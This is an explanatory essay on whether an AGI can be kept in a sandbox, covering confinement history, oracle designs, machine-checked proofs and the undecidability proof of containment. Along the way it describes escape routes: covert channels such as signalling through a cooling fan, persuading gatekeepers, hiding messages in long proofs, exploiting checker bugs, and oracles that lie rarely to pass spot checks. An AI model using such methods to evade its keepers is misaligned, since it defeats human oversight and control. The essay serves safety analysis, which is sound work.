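# Can an AGI Be Contained in a Sandbox, and How Far Does the Question Depend on Whether AGI Is Built?

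## The containment worry and the conditions it rests on

AI containment means keeping an AI system's effects on the world within limits its operators set. Most discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Nobody can be sure beforehand how such a system would behave, so one long-standing proposal is to run it on a computer with no network connection and no control over machinery, and to take only its answers. The standard objection is that a system intelligent enough to give useful answers could also find a way to escape.

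Programmers call this sort of isolated computing environment a sandbox, and older writing about AGI calls it a "box". The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, defines AI boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world at large, except for limited communication with a human contact. This contact, the gatekeeper, talks to the confined system and can give it more access. Without a gatekeeper, no one could get answers from the system. The objection therefore involves a technical question, whether the keepers can stop the system from acting on the world directly, and a human one, whether they can stop it from talking a gatekeeper into letting it out.

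Escape means any effect or exchange of information beyond the keepers' limits that the keepers did not authorise. A program that copies itself onto the internet has escaped, but a message smuggled past the keepers also counts, even if the program never leaves the machine.

The worry also depends on the system's abilities and goals. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every field. An AGI need not be that capable, so a sandbox that would be useless against a superintelligence might work quite well against an AGI with the abilities of a competent professional. Writers often shift from discussing AGI to discussing superintelligence. The LessWrong entry, for instance, doubts that anyone could box an AGI in the long term, because the AGI might be a superintelligence. The essay *Why We Need Friendly AI* likewise answers the question "why not just keep potentially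 dangerous AIs safely confined" by saying that confinement would set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend and would reject. This can happen without malice. For example, if a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting lists and the system does so by deleting patients from them, its means make it misaligned even though the hospital chose the aim.

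### Confinement before AGI

The technical problem began with ordinary commercial software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs confidential data through someone else's program. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, the customer would probably never find out. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of running a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. The solution had to work for any program, including one written to cheat.

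Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later, but others take more ingenuity. Many operating systems refuse to open a file for one program while another is writing to it. A confined program can signal a 1 by opening a file and a 0 by leaving it closed, and a program outside can read the bit by trying to open the same file and checking for an error. Two more files act as clocks, showing when a bit is ready and when it has arrived. The confined program could also hide a few bits in the bill for its services. Or it could vary its load on the machine while a cooperating program running alongside measures the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information. Noise on the channel does not protect the customer, because standard coding methods get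 a message through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the system, though it may take a long time.

A confined program can do none of this if it keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. Lampson called this rule total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because even reading input or sharing the processor involves the supervisor, the core of the operating system. He proposed looser rules instead. Any untrusted program that the confined program calls must also be confined. The customer who calls the confined program decides in advance what goes into the bill and each covert channel, and the supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. A customer who finds this too inefficient can accept some leakage and cap its rate. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but conceded that there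 was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

*The AI containment problem*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, points out that the AI version of the problem descends directly from Lampson's note, but the two problems differ in two ways. First, Lampson's definition exempts the caller, who is supposed to receive the output. He had no reason to fear that a payroll report would sway the customer reading it. With an AGI, the caller is the gatekeeper, and persuasion would happen through the exempted channel. Second, Lampson's program has an owner outside who knows the code and is waiting for the signal. A newly built AGI might have no such accomplice, which would make containment at least slightly easier, because a covert channel is of little use without someone to receive the signal.

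### Good's condition and Drexler's cage

While Lampson was concerned with secrets, the statistician I. J. Good had already described the kind of machine that would later make confinement look urgent. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of improvement that would end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how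 to keep it under control".

According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, people who quote the passage very often stop just before that proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was in favour of building it, but he made the benefit depend on the machine's disposition, and he expected the method of control to come from the machine itself. That expectation is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it as a safety plan, because a machine that only seemed docile could give advice that set it free, and the people reading the advice might not be able to distinguish it from the sound advice a docile machine would give.

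Two decades later, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler introduced the proposal to confine such machines. He estimated that brainlike hardware could run about a million times faster than a brain, and he pictured a water-cooled block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that did a year of a human engineer's design work every ten seconds. He warned that AI systems with social abilities could be a grave threat if people failed to prepare for them. He proposed surrounding such machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely.

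In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described Drexler's scheme as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He argued this through a thought experiment about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, the same ratio Drexler used. He also objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it plainly less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would then favour the rival.

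### The order of Vinge's questions

People remember the essay for that verdict, but Vinge reached it only after considering two other questions. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which machines, or people joined to machines, become more intelligent than humans and older ways of predicting the future stop working. He expected it between 2005 and 2030, but his section on avoiding it begins by considering that it might never happen.

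Vinge mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, and then a workshop on thinking machines held in August 1992. Most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been as much as ten billion times too weak. Vinge conceded that if Penrose, Searle or this minority were right, progress might level off and nothing would ever "wake up".

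Next he asks whether people could prevent the Singularity if it were possible, and answers that competition would defeat any ban. His third question is about confinement. Last, he asks how bad the result would be if neither prevention nor confinement worked. He answers "pretty bad", and says human extinction is one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening.

Each of these questions arises only if the previous one has a particular answer. A reader convinced by Penrose needs no opinion about sandboxes, and someone certain that no sandbox would hold an AGI has still learned nothing about whether there will ever be one. A lot of argument on this subject goes wrong by overlooking this. One person says that an AGI would escape from any sandbox, another replies that AGI is a fantasy, and each thinks the other is refuted. Both could be right, because the first is only saying what would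 happen if an AGI existed, and the second is denying that one will.

Careful writers separate the question of whether an AGI could be contained from the question of whether one will be built. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to bring the containment worry to a wide readership, Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is near. Slow progress in AI therefore doesn't refute the argument, but the argument alone isn't enough to judge how much to worry.

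### The argument in five premises

Vinge's sequence still skips a couple of steps. He never asks separately whether the machine would have aims its makers reject. He says only that it would not be humanity's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, whereas Good's proviso had left the matter open. And he takes it for granted that somebody would try Drexler's cage. With those steps put in, the argument has five premises:

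1. Developers build AGI.
2. The AGI is misaligned.
3. Its developers try to confine it.
4. It can get out, and it does.
5. Great harm follows.

Premise 1 is the building condition, and premise 2 is the misalignment condition. Premise 4 contains two claims, since a system that could escape might never do so, either because it has no reason to or because someone switches it off first. Critics object to different parts of the argument, and some of them would disagree with each other about most other things.

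Penrose and Searle are the traditional opponents of premise 1, though Searle fits only roughly. He denies that running a program could amount to understanding, but a machine that did most intellectual work without understanding any of it would still be an AGI in the sense used here. Drexler (2018) raises a different doubt in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He now expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each perform tasks, which would leave no single general agent to contain. Supporters of a ban also oppose premise 1 in a way, because they want to prevent AGI from being built, though they don't predict that it will stay unbuilt.

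Premise 2 also draws both forecasters and reformers. Some people expect developers to succeed in giving AI systems the aims they intend. Others, including Good in 1959, treat this as a goal to work towards. *Why We Need Friendly AI* takes the second view, arguing that encoding humane values in a machine is hard but may be possible.

Premise 3 is open to doubt because developers might not bother to confine an AGI. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the expectation that prudent teams will test an AGI extensively before using it, and that the testing may itself be dangerous, which is a reason to do it inside a container. Less careful teams might not take that precaution. Vinge's point about competition also applies here, because a confined system may lose out to a rival's unconfined one. But rejecting premise 3 is not reassuring, because a misaligned AGI that nobody confined has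 no need to escape, and the argument then goes directly from premise 2 to premise 5.

Defenders of containment deny premise 4, though most claim only modest benefits for containment. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, grants that confinement has a poor reputation as a solution but argues that, as an additional measure, it could still stop some treacherous AIs, meaning systems that behave well only until they are strong enough not to have to. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates "oracles", confined AIs that can only answer questions, as "not particularly safe" yet strictly safer than AIs without that restriction. Neither work claims that a sandbox would hold a superintelligence, but both reject the inference that a sandbox is worthless because it might fail.

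Someone who denies the remaining premise, premise 5, may think that an escaped system would lack the money, equipment or time to do great damage before people noticed and responded, or that it might have the power to do so but not use it that way. Vinge mentions a rule that Good once proposed, which is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He reports that most of his friends did not believe in it, but he thought that if humans could follow it, that might be some evidence of how plausible kindness from a superior mind would be. People might well track down and shut off an AGI of roughly human ability, but they would have far less chance against a superintelligence, so its kindness would matter more.

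## What counts as containment, and whether a contained AGI could be useful

Whether developers can contain an AGI depends partly on what counts as containment. Writers on the subject use at least three standards, and a system can meet one while failing another.

The best-known standard for containment concerns information. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) describes the problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside unless the people in charge have authorised it. This covers covert channels as well as official ones. Yampolskiy's IAI essay gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

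Under the second standard, which concerns effects, an AI is contained if it changes nothing in the outside world without its keepers' authorisation. Under the third, which concerns harm, it is contained as long as it does no damage outside, whatever else it does. Four cases show how far the three standards differ.

| Case | No unauthorised exchange of information | No unauthorised effect | No harmful effect |
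|---|---|---|---|
| A computer sealed in concrete | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| A system that answers one yes/no question a day | Contained, if nothing but the answer gets out | Contained, if people use the answer only as the keepers approved | Depends on the question |
| An engineer builds a device she does not understand from the system's design | Contained | Not contained, if the device does something the keepers did not know about | Depends on the device |
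| Outsiders steal a copy of the system | Not contained | Not contained once the thieves run it | Depends on what the thieves do with it |

Even the concrete case is not quite perfect containment, because the computer draws power and somebody gets the electricity bill, which is one of the channels Lampson worried about. But this hardly matters if nobody is looking for a message in the bill.

The daily yes/no question is a harder case. If the keepers ask whether a new vaccine is safe to give to everyone and the system falsely answers yes, the result could be catastrophic, even though no unauthorised information crossed the boundary and the keepers themselves approved the vaccinations.

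In the engineer's case, every message went through the approved channel, so the information standard was met. Whether there was an unauthorised effect depends on what the keepers authorised. If they approved a battery that also does something they never noticed, it seems wrong to say they approved that too. Similarly, a patient who consents to one operation has not consented to a second one that the surgeon performs at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the boundaries around an AI can be inadequate even without a technical escape, because users can act on what they read through a text-only interface.

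The stolen copy is the reverse case, because the system may have done nothing. Read literally, Yampolskiy's definition might not cover it, since the AI exchanged no information with anybody. Most keepers would still call it a containment failure, and for AI companies, preventing this sort of failure is close to the main meaning of "containment". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' written safety policies, treats "containment measures" as another name for security measures. The companies' scores ranged from 0% to 74%. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, on showing that the measures would be good enough, because it uses formal methods to verify some of them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead uses "containment" for the steps that stop an incident already under way. So two people who say that containment failed may be talking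 about different kinds of events.

The harm standard is closest to what people care about, but a guard cannot apply it just by inspecting a message. It requires someone to foresee what each message will lead to, or else a harm filter, a procedure that lets a program run only if it is harmless. The information standard is easier to enforce, but even if keepers enforced it perfectly, a message they approved could still ruin them. The broad definition of escape, which covers both unauthorised effects and unauthorised exchanges, is therefore the most workable, as long as approval covers only what the keepers understood they were approving. Under this definition, an escape is not always harmful, and containment does not guarantee safety, because keepers can knowingly authorise something that turns out badly.

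### Chalmers's dilemma

Yampolskiy was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 discussed an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. Developers would create AI systems inside a simulated world that nothing could leak out of. People would watch the systems act freely there and decide later whether to give them access to the real world.

Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting, an AI must have some effect on people, who must at least be able to observe it. Observing it leaks information from the simulated world into theirs. The only way to prevent this is for nobody to observe the AI, in which case there is no reason to build it.

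This is correct as a point about information, but it uses a stricter standard than any of the three above. Chalmers counts every bit that gets out as a leak, whereas Yampolskiy counts only unauthorised ones, and keepers can authorise themselves to look. Lampson loosened the standard in a similar way when he gave up on total isolation. The danger remains under the looser definition, and the question becomes whether the keepers can safely authorise any information worth having.

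Chalmers's less familiar argument is that keepers must also stop information from leaking *in*. People control the exits from the simulated world, so a system that wants to leave must get them to open one, which requires knowing what people are like. Even without talking to its observers, a system that had read human texts could work out how they think, then behave inside its own world in whatever way would make them let it out. Chalmers therefore recommended not communicating with the systems and not giving them information about humans. He conceded that some information would get in anyway, because humans design the simulated world and a clever inhabitant might infer things about them from the world's quirks.

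This advice has become less practical. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so an AGI built that way would start out knowing most of what Chalmers wanted to hide. Even a system trained on something else would learn from its work. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates restricting the input as one of the less useful precautions, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question, and its keepers could not tell how much they had revealed. Withholding information also limits what the system can do, since one that knows nothing about human bodies will not cure human diseases. Mathematics is perhaps the best exception, because a theorem prover doesn't need information about people.

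Chalmers expected that a superintelligence would escape a simulated world if it wanted to, but he thought containment had better prospects with earlier and weaker systems, which people could probably observe for a while without giving them control. He also thought that building AI in a simulation was almost certainly safer than giving it a body.

Observing a contained AGI has some value in itself, which is why *The AGI Containment Problem* proposed a container for testing. In a follow-up, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) set out guidelines for sandboxes that guard against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside. If testers find that the system would have cheated them, they have learned something very important without using anything it made, so "pointless" is too strong. But a company that has spent billions on an AGI will also want to use what it produces.

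### Alice's hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence, agree that burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete would work, but call the result "safe, but useless". Developers want a superintelligence because it could invent things that no human could. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* considers letting the AI talk to one carefully chosen person, Alice. To deliver its inventions, she would almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI would then be acting on the world through her.

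This argument works even if Alice can't be bribed, flattered or frightened, because she only has to do her job, which is to carry out the design she was given. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* briefly mentions the same danger, describing brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" in it. People often take the argument to mean that the AI would talk Alice into setting it free. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could, but manipulation is a separate problem.

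The argument relies on the premise that people cannot check what they could not have invented. Yudkowsky and Soares compare verifying a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens who had a strong incentive to trick you. The premise seems right for a complicated machine, but it is false as a general rule, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute or two, whether or not the person who filled it in was honest. If Alice acted only on answers she could check this easily, she would know what she was relying on. The disagreement is then about how much valuable work produces answers like these, and what else might come out along with the answer.

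### Oracles and short answers

The best-known defence of restricted outputs is *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on oracles that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2012. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter treatment of the same ideas, argues that a good physical box at least denies the system access to a factory, leaving social engineering as its main way out. It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts for itself. Libertarians and communists would want to give an independent AI very different values, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

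The keepers can then limit the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". They can also reset it after every run, which makes it harder for the oracle to pursue a plan over many questions. If they ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time, they can check a random sample, chosen after the oracle has answered so that it cannot behave well only on the test questions. The paper suggests checking a thousand answers, which would detect an oracle that lies often. But if the oracle lies once in ten thousand answers, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including a lie, so an oracle that waits to lie until it gets one important question would probably pass.

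Limiting the output is easier to reason about, because the keepers can count the possible messages. A yes/no answer carries one bit, and each further answer doubles the number of messages the system could have sent. Twenty answers allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different messages. At the usual eight bits per character, 20 bits is less than three characters of text, which leaves little room for blackmail. Allowing "undetermined" as a third answer raises the total to about 3.5 billion messages, or roughly 32 bits. If each answer is instead a probability given to three digits, twenty answers carry about 200 bits, enough for a short sentence. A system giving one yes/no answer a day would need about 22,000 years to send a one-megabyte file, which is 8 million bits.

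A tight limit on output protects against anything the system would have to send out whole, such as a computer virus or the design of a machine, because neither fits in twenty bits. The limit doesn't control what people do with the output, so it gives no protection against a false answer to a momentous question, as with the vaccine.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to design oracles that would be safe even if they were arbitrarily intelligent. They assumed that at least one thing an oracle could say would lead to its release, and that the oracle would find it. Their low-bandwidth oracle therefore chooses from a fixed list of answers from which the keepers have excluded anything dangerous. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, so the keepers have to guess low.

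If the keepers guess that only short messages are safe, they may be tempted to combine several. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is safe alone, but the two oracles might choose halves that are dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting an answer only if the keepers can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. A single oracle raises the same problem if it maximizes its reward over many questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it maximize only its reward for the next one.

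Their other design puts no limit on the length of the answer and tries to remove the motive for manipulation instead. With some small probability, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone for good. An automatic system then waits to see what really happens and scores the prediction. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and is off before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

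R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by writing something that would influence a reader. Its best policy is to predict what F will be if the answer stays hidden.

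People do not always want to know what would happen if an oracle's prediction stayed hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, each company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when the predictions stayed hidden, but not when people saw them. An oracle of this kind would be poor at predicting share prices, which a published forecast can change, but fine for eclipses. The automatic scoring also needs real outcomes, so if people ask whether a treatment works, they must test it whenever the answer stays hidden.

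A bigger limitation of the scoring scheme is that it controls the oracle through its desire for reward, and a misaligned AGI might want something else. Restricting the oracle to a fixed list of answers works whatever the system wants, at least for a single question. That makes it the more reliable design, though its answers give much less information.

### Answers that a machine can check

A more ambitious approach is to let the system produce something long and have a machine check it. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, considered this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), using a genie that hates humanity and can speak only through a filter. Suppose the filter lets through only valid proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Christiano objected that the genie could choose among the many ways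 to write a valid proof, and so could encode a threat or some other message that tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence.

One remedy is to withhold the proof and release only the verdict. The checker reads the proof, reports "valid" or "not valid" after a fixed time so that the genie can't send a message through the delay, and destroys the file. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* extends the idea from theorems to every problem in NP, the class of yes/no questions where a "yes" comes with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a set of exams fits into ten days, where the certificate is the timetable. A "yes" can be trusted whoever supplied the certificate, but a "no" may just mean that the genie withheld a valid one.

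Christiano hoped to recover the whole proof from verdicts alone. The owner would ask one genie after another whether it could find a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until one succeeded, then work out that proof bit by bit. The result would be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs available, so no genie would have chosen it. With a more efficient search, about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long. But the method depends on every genie producing a proof whenever it can. If several withheld the short proofs, the search would end at a longer one that suited them. Christiano expected the threat of punishment to prevent this, but after readers objected, he added a note saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

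Some problems avoid the difficulty because they have only one right answer. A system asked to list the prime factors of a number in ascending order can choose only whether to reply. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano points out that the keepers can release a verified answer to such a problem, but that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence the keepers through the one it picks.

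### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Sixteen years later, Christiano's example became real. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for humans to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

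A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the checkers took less than half an hour. Mathematicians could therefore accept the theorem without waiting for someone to read the proof and without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

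Nobody was trying to contain Claude, so the episode tested the checking and not any sandbox. But if a misaligned AGI in a sandbox had written the same file, the people containing it would have to decide what they could safely do with the file.

They could accept the verdict if they had written the theorem themselves. A checker confirms that a proof fits the formal statement it came with, which may not be the statement people had in mind. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem stating that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. It seems to state that primes are odd, but no number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true and worthless. Mismatches can also be innocent. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, discusses the mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. Of 290 results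 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. The Riemann proof did not have this problem, because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

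The keepers would also have to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept each proof, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do so without being asked. The usual protection is to run several checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

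None of this makes the file itself safe to handle. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so anyone who compiled an AGI's proof on an ordinary computer would be running the AGI's code. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source couldn't interfere. Lean's own timeline describes Comparator, one of the tools that matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, as a "sandboxed judge". Even an inert file may come from an enemy, and proving that a checker never accepts a false theorem doesn't rule out a maliciously crafted file taking over the checker's machine.

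A reader of the file might also find much more in it than the verdict, which is one bit. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), gives the size of the export as 61.6 gigabytes, or about 493 billion bits. Most of that is the ordinary bulk of a very long proof, but the author still had many choices that make no difference to its validity, such as what to call a lemma or which of two routes to take. A hostile author could use a tiny fraction of those choices to hide a message longer than this page.

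This matters because mathematicians want more than the verdict. As Torres notes, the checks establish the theorem without explaining it, and people expect to spend years extracting the ideas. Christiano's filter would have destroyed those ideas. By contrast, Buzzard's *FLT* (2026) reports that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Anthropic's AI produced in September followed a human exposition from 1995, so mathematicians already had the ideas and gained mainly a certificate.

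### Which tasks have a check

*Relevant limited AI* objects that a machine that only reports which theorems are provable would be trustworthy but not obviously useful, because nobody has described a plan for using it to get humanity out of danger. A contained AGI could fail this demanding test and still be worth a great deal of money. But much of the work in research is deciding what to prove, and a machine that only checks other people's statements cannot help much with that.

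Software is the most promising extension. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told The Peterman Post that if you can state mathematically what you care about in a program, you can verify it. An AGI could then write a program and a proof that the program meets the keepers' specification. The danger is in what the specification leaves out. A program proven to sort a list correctly could also send the list to someone, unless the specification forbids that.

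Other tasks have weaker checks. A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, which is how the automatic scoring of hidden answers works, but that is too late for anyone who has already acted on it. Laboratory tests can show that a new drug shrinks tumours in mice, but not that it will have no other effect on a billion people over thirty years. There is no checker for advice about whether a law is wise or whether an AGI is ready for release, so the keepers have to rely on their own judgement.

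*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, would push the boundary much further. It proposes building physical infrastructure that relies on the fact that even the most powerful AGI cannot prove a false theorem. DNA synthesis machines, for instance, would not run without a proof of safety. If this worked, Alice could build the device, because she would have a proof that it was harmless. But any such proof is about a mathematical model of the device and its surroundings, and somebody would first have to define "safe for humans" mathematically. It is easier to leave something out of that definition than out of the specification for a sorting program, and an AGI looking for the gap would have the whole physical world to search.

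## The proof that perfect containment cannot be computed

An AGI would be easier to contain if a filter could correctly judge whether any program is harmful. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such filter can exist, and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof, which builds on a much older result about whether programs ever finish, is sound but supports a narrower conclusion than the title.

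### The halting problem

A program that counts down from 10 and stops at zero will finish. If it starts at −1 instead, it will run forever. It is much harder to tell whether some other short programs will stop. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds one for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no such numbers exist, so the program runs forever if the theorem is true. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Running the program would not have settled the question, because a program that is still running after a century might stop the next day.

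The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would halt on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would halt on its own text. The contrary program then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When it is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction is wrong.

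Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the procedure to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails for a book whose author has promised to look up its entry and do the opposite.

Computer scientists call a yes/no problem undecidable if no procedure answers every case correctly in a finite time. The word applies to the whole collection of cases. For one program and one input, a correct procedure always exists, because either "always print yes" or "always print no" gives the right answer. It can be hard to tell which of the two is correct, but often it isn't, as the countdown shows.

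### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues write R for a superintelligence's program and D for its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. They call the superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Their strategy uses two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the difficulty is in writing Harm.

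The proof then constructs a program that defeats it. HarmHumans() is a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. It might open the floodgates of a dam, for instance. HaltHarm(T, I) takes any program T and any input I, and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

The first step hurts nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. The second step happens only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it, so Harm cannot exist.

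If T is the Fermat program, the floodgates open only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. To reliably pass this program as harmless, a filter would first have to determine whether the theorem is true. The proof does not depend on intelligence and applies even to this program, which has none.

The theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be just one program, so Alfonseca and colleagues add assumptions to connect the two. They assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. They also assume that D includes every input such a machine could run, and that R can execute HarmHumans(). They conclude, as a corollary, that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

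Something far less capable than a superintelligence could meet the proof's simulation requirement. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. A patient clerk would therefore meet the requirement, and that does not stop employers from hiring clerks.

An AGI that can run any program also need not let the result decide whether it does harm. Suppose a user tells an AGI to run a program and open a dam's floodgates if the program ever finishes. If the AGI would obey, predicting its behaviour for every such request requires solving the halting problem. If it would always refuse, the prediction is easy, even though the AGI could run the same programs.

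### Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also use a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It states that if the behaviour of some programs has a given property and the behaviour of others lacks it, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. The theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, not of its description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a procedure can easily decide.

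The standard proof takes a program known to have the property and builds a new one that first runs T on I, discards the result, and then behaves like the known program. The new program has the property if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets past running T. HaltHarm is the same construction with harm as the property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accordingly traces the core of the argument to Rice and says that it is not original.

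Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and warn that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. No test could recognise every superintelligent program, but people would not need one to notice a system outperforming the best experts in many fields.

Matthew Fox (2024), a physicist at the University of Colorado, disputes this use of the theorem because he finds that it cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. One difficulty is that Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, whereas harm also depends on where the output goes. The same numbers might open a dam's gates if sent to one machine but only jam a printer if sent to another. HaltHarm avoids this difficulty only because HarmHumans() is harmful by assumption.

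### Filters that may refuse

The theorem rules out a procedure that accepts every program and input, always finishes, and always correctly distinguishes harmful programs from harmless ones. It doesn't apply to a filter that lacks even one of these properties.

A filter that blocks everything, for example, never lets a harmful program run. It fails only because Control must also allow harmless programs. A more useful filter would approve the programs it could prove harmless and block the rest. It would also never let a harmful program run, and it could approve an unlimited number of harmless ones.

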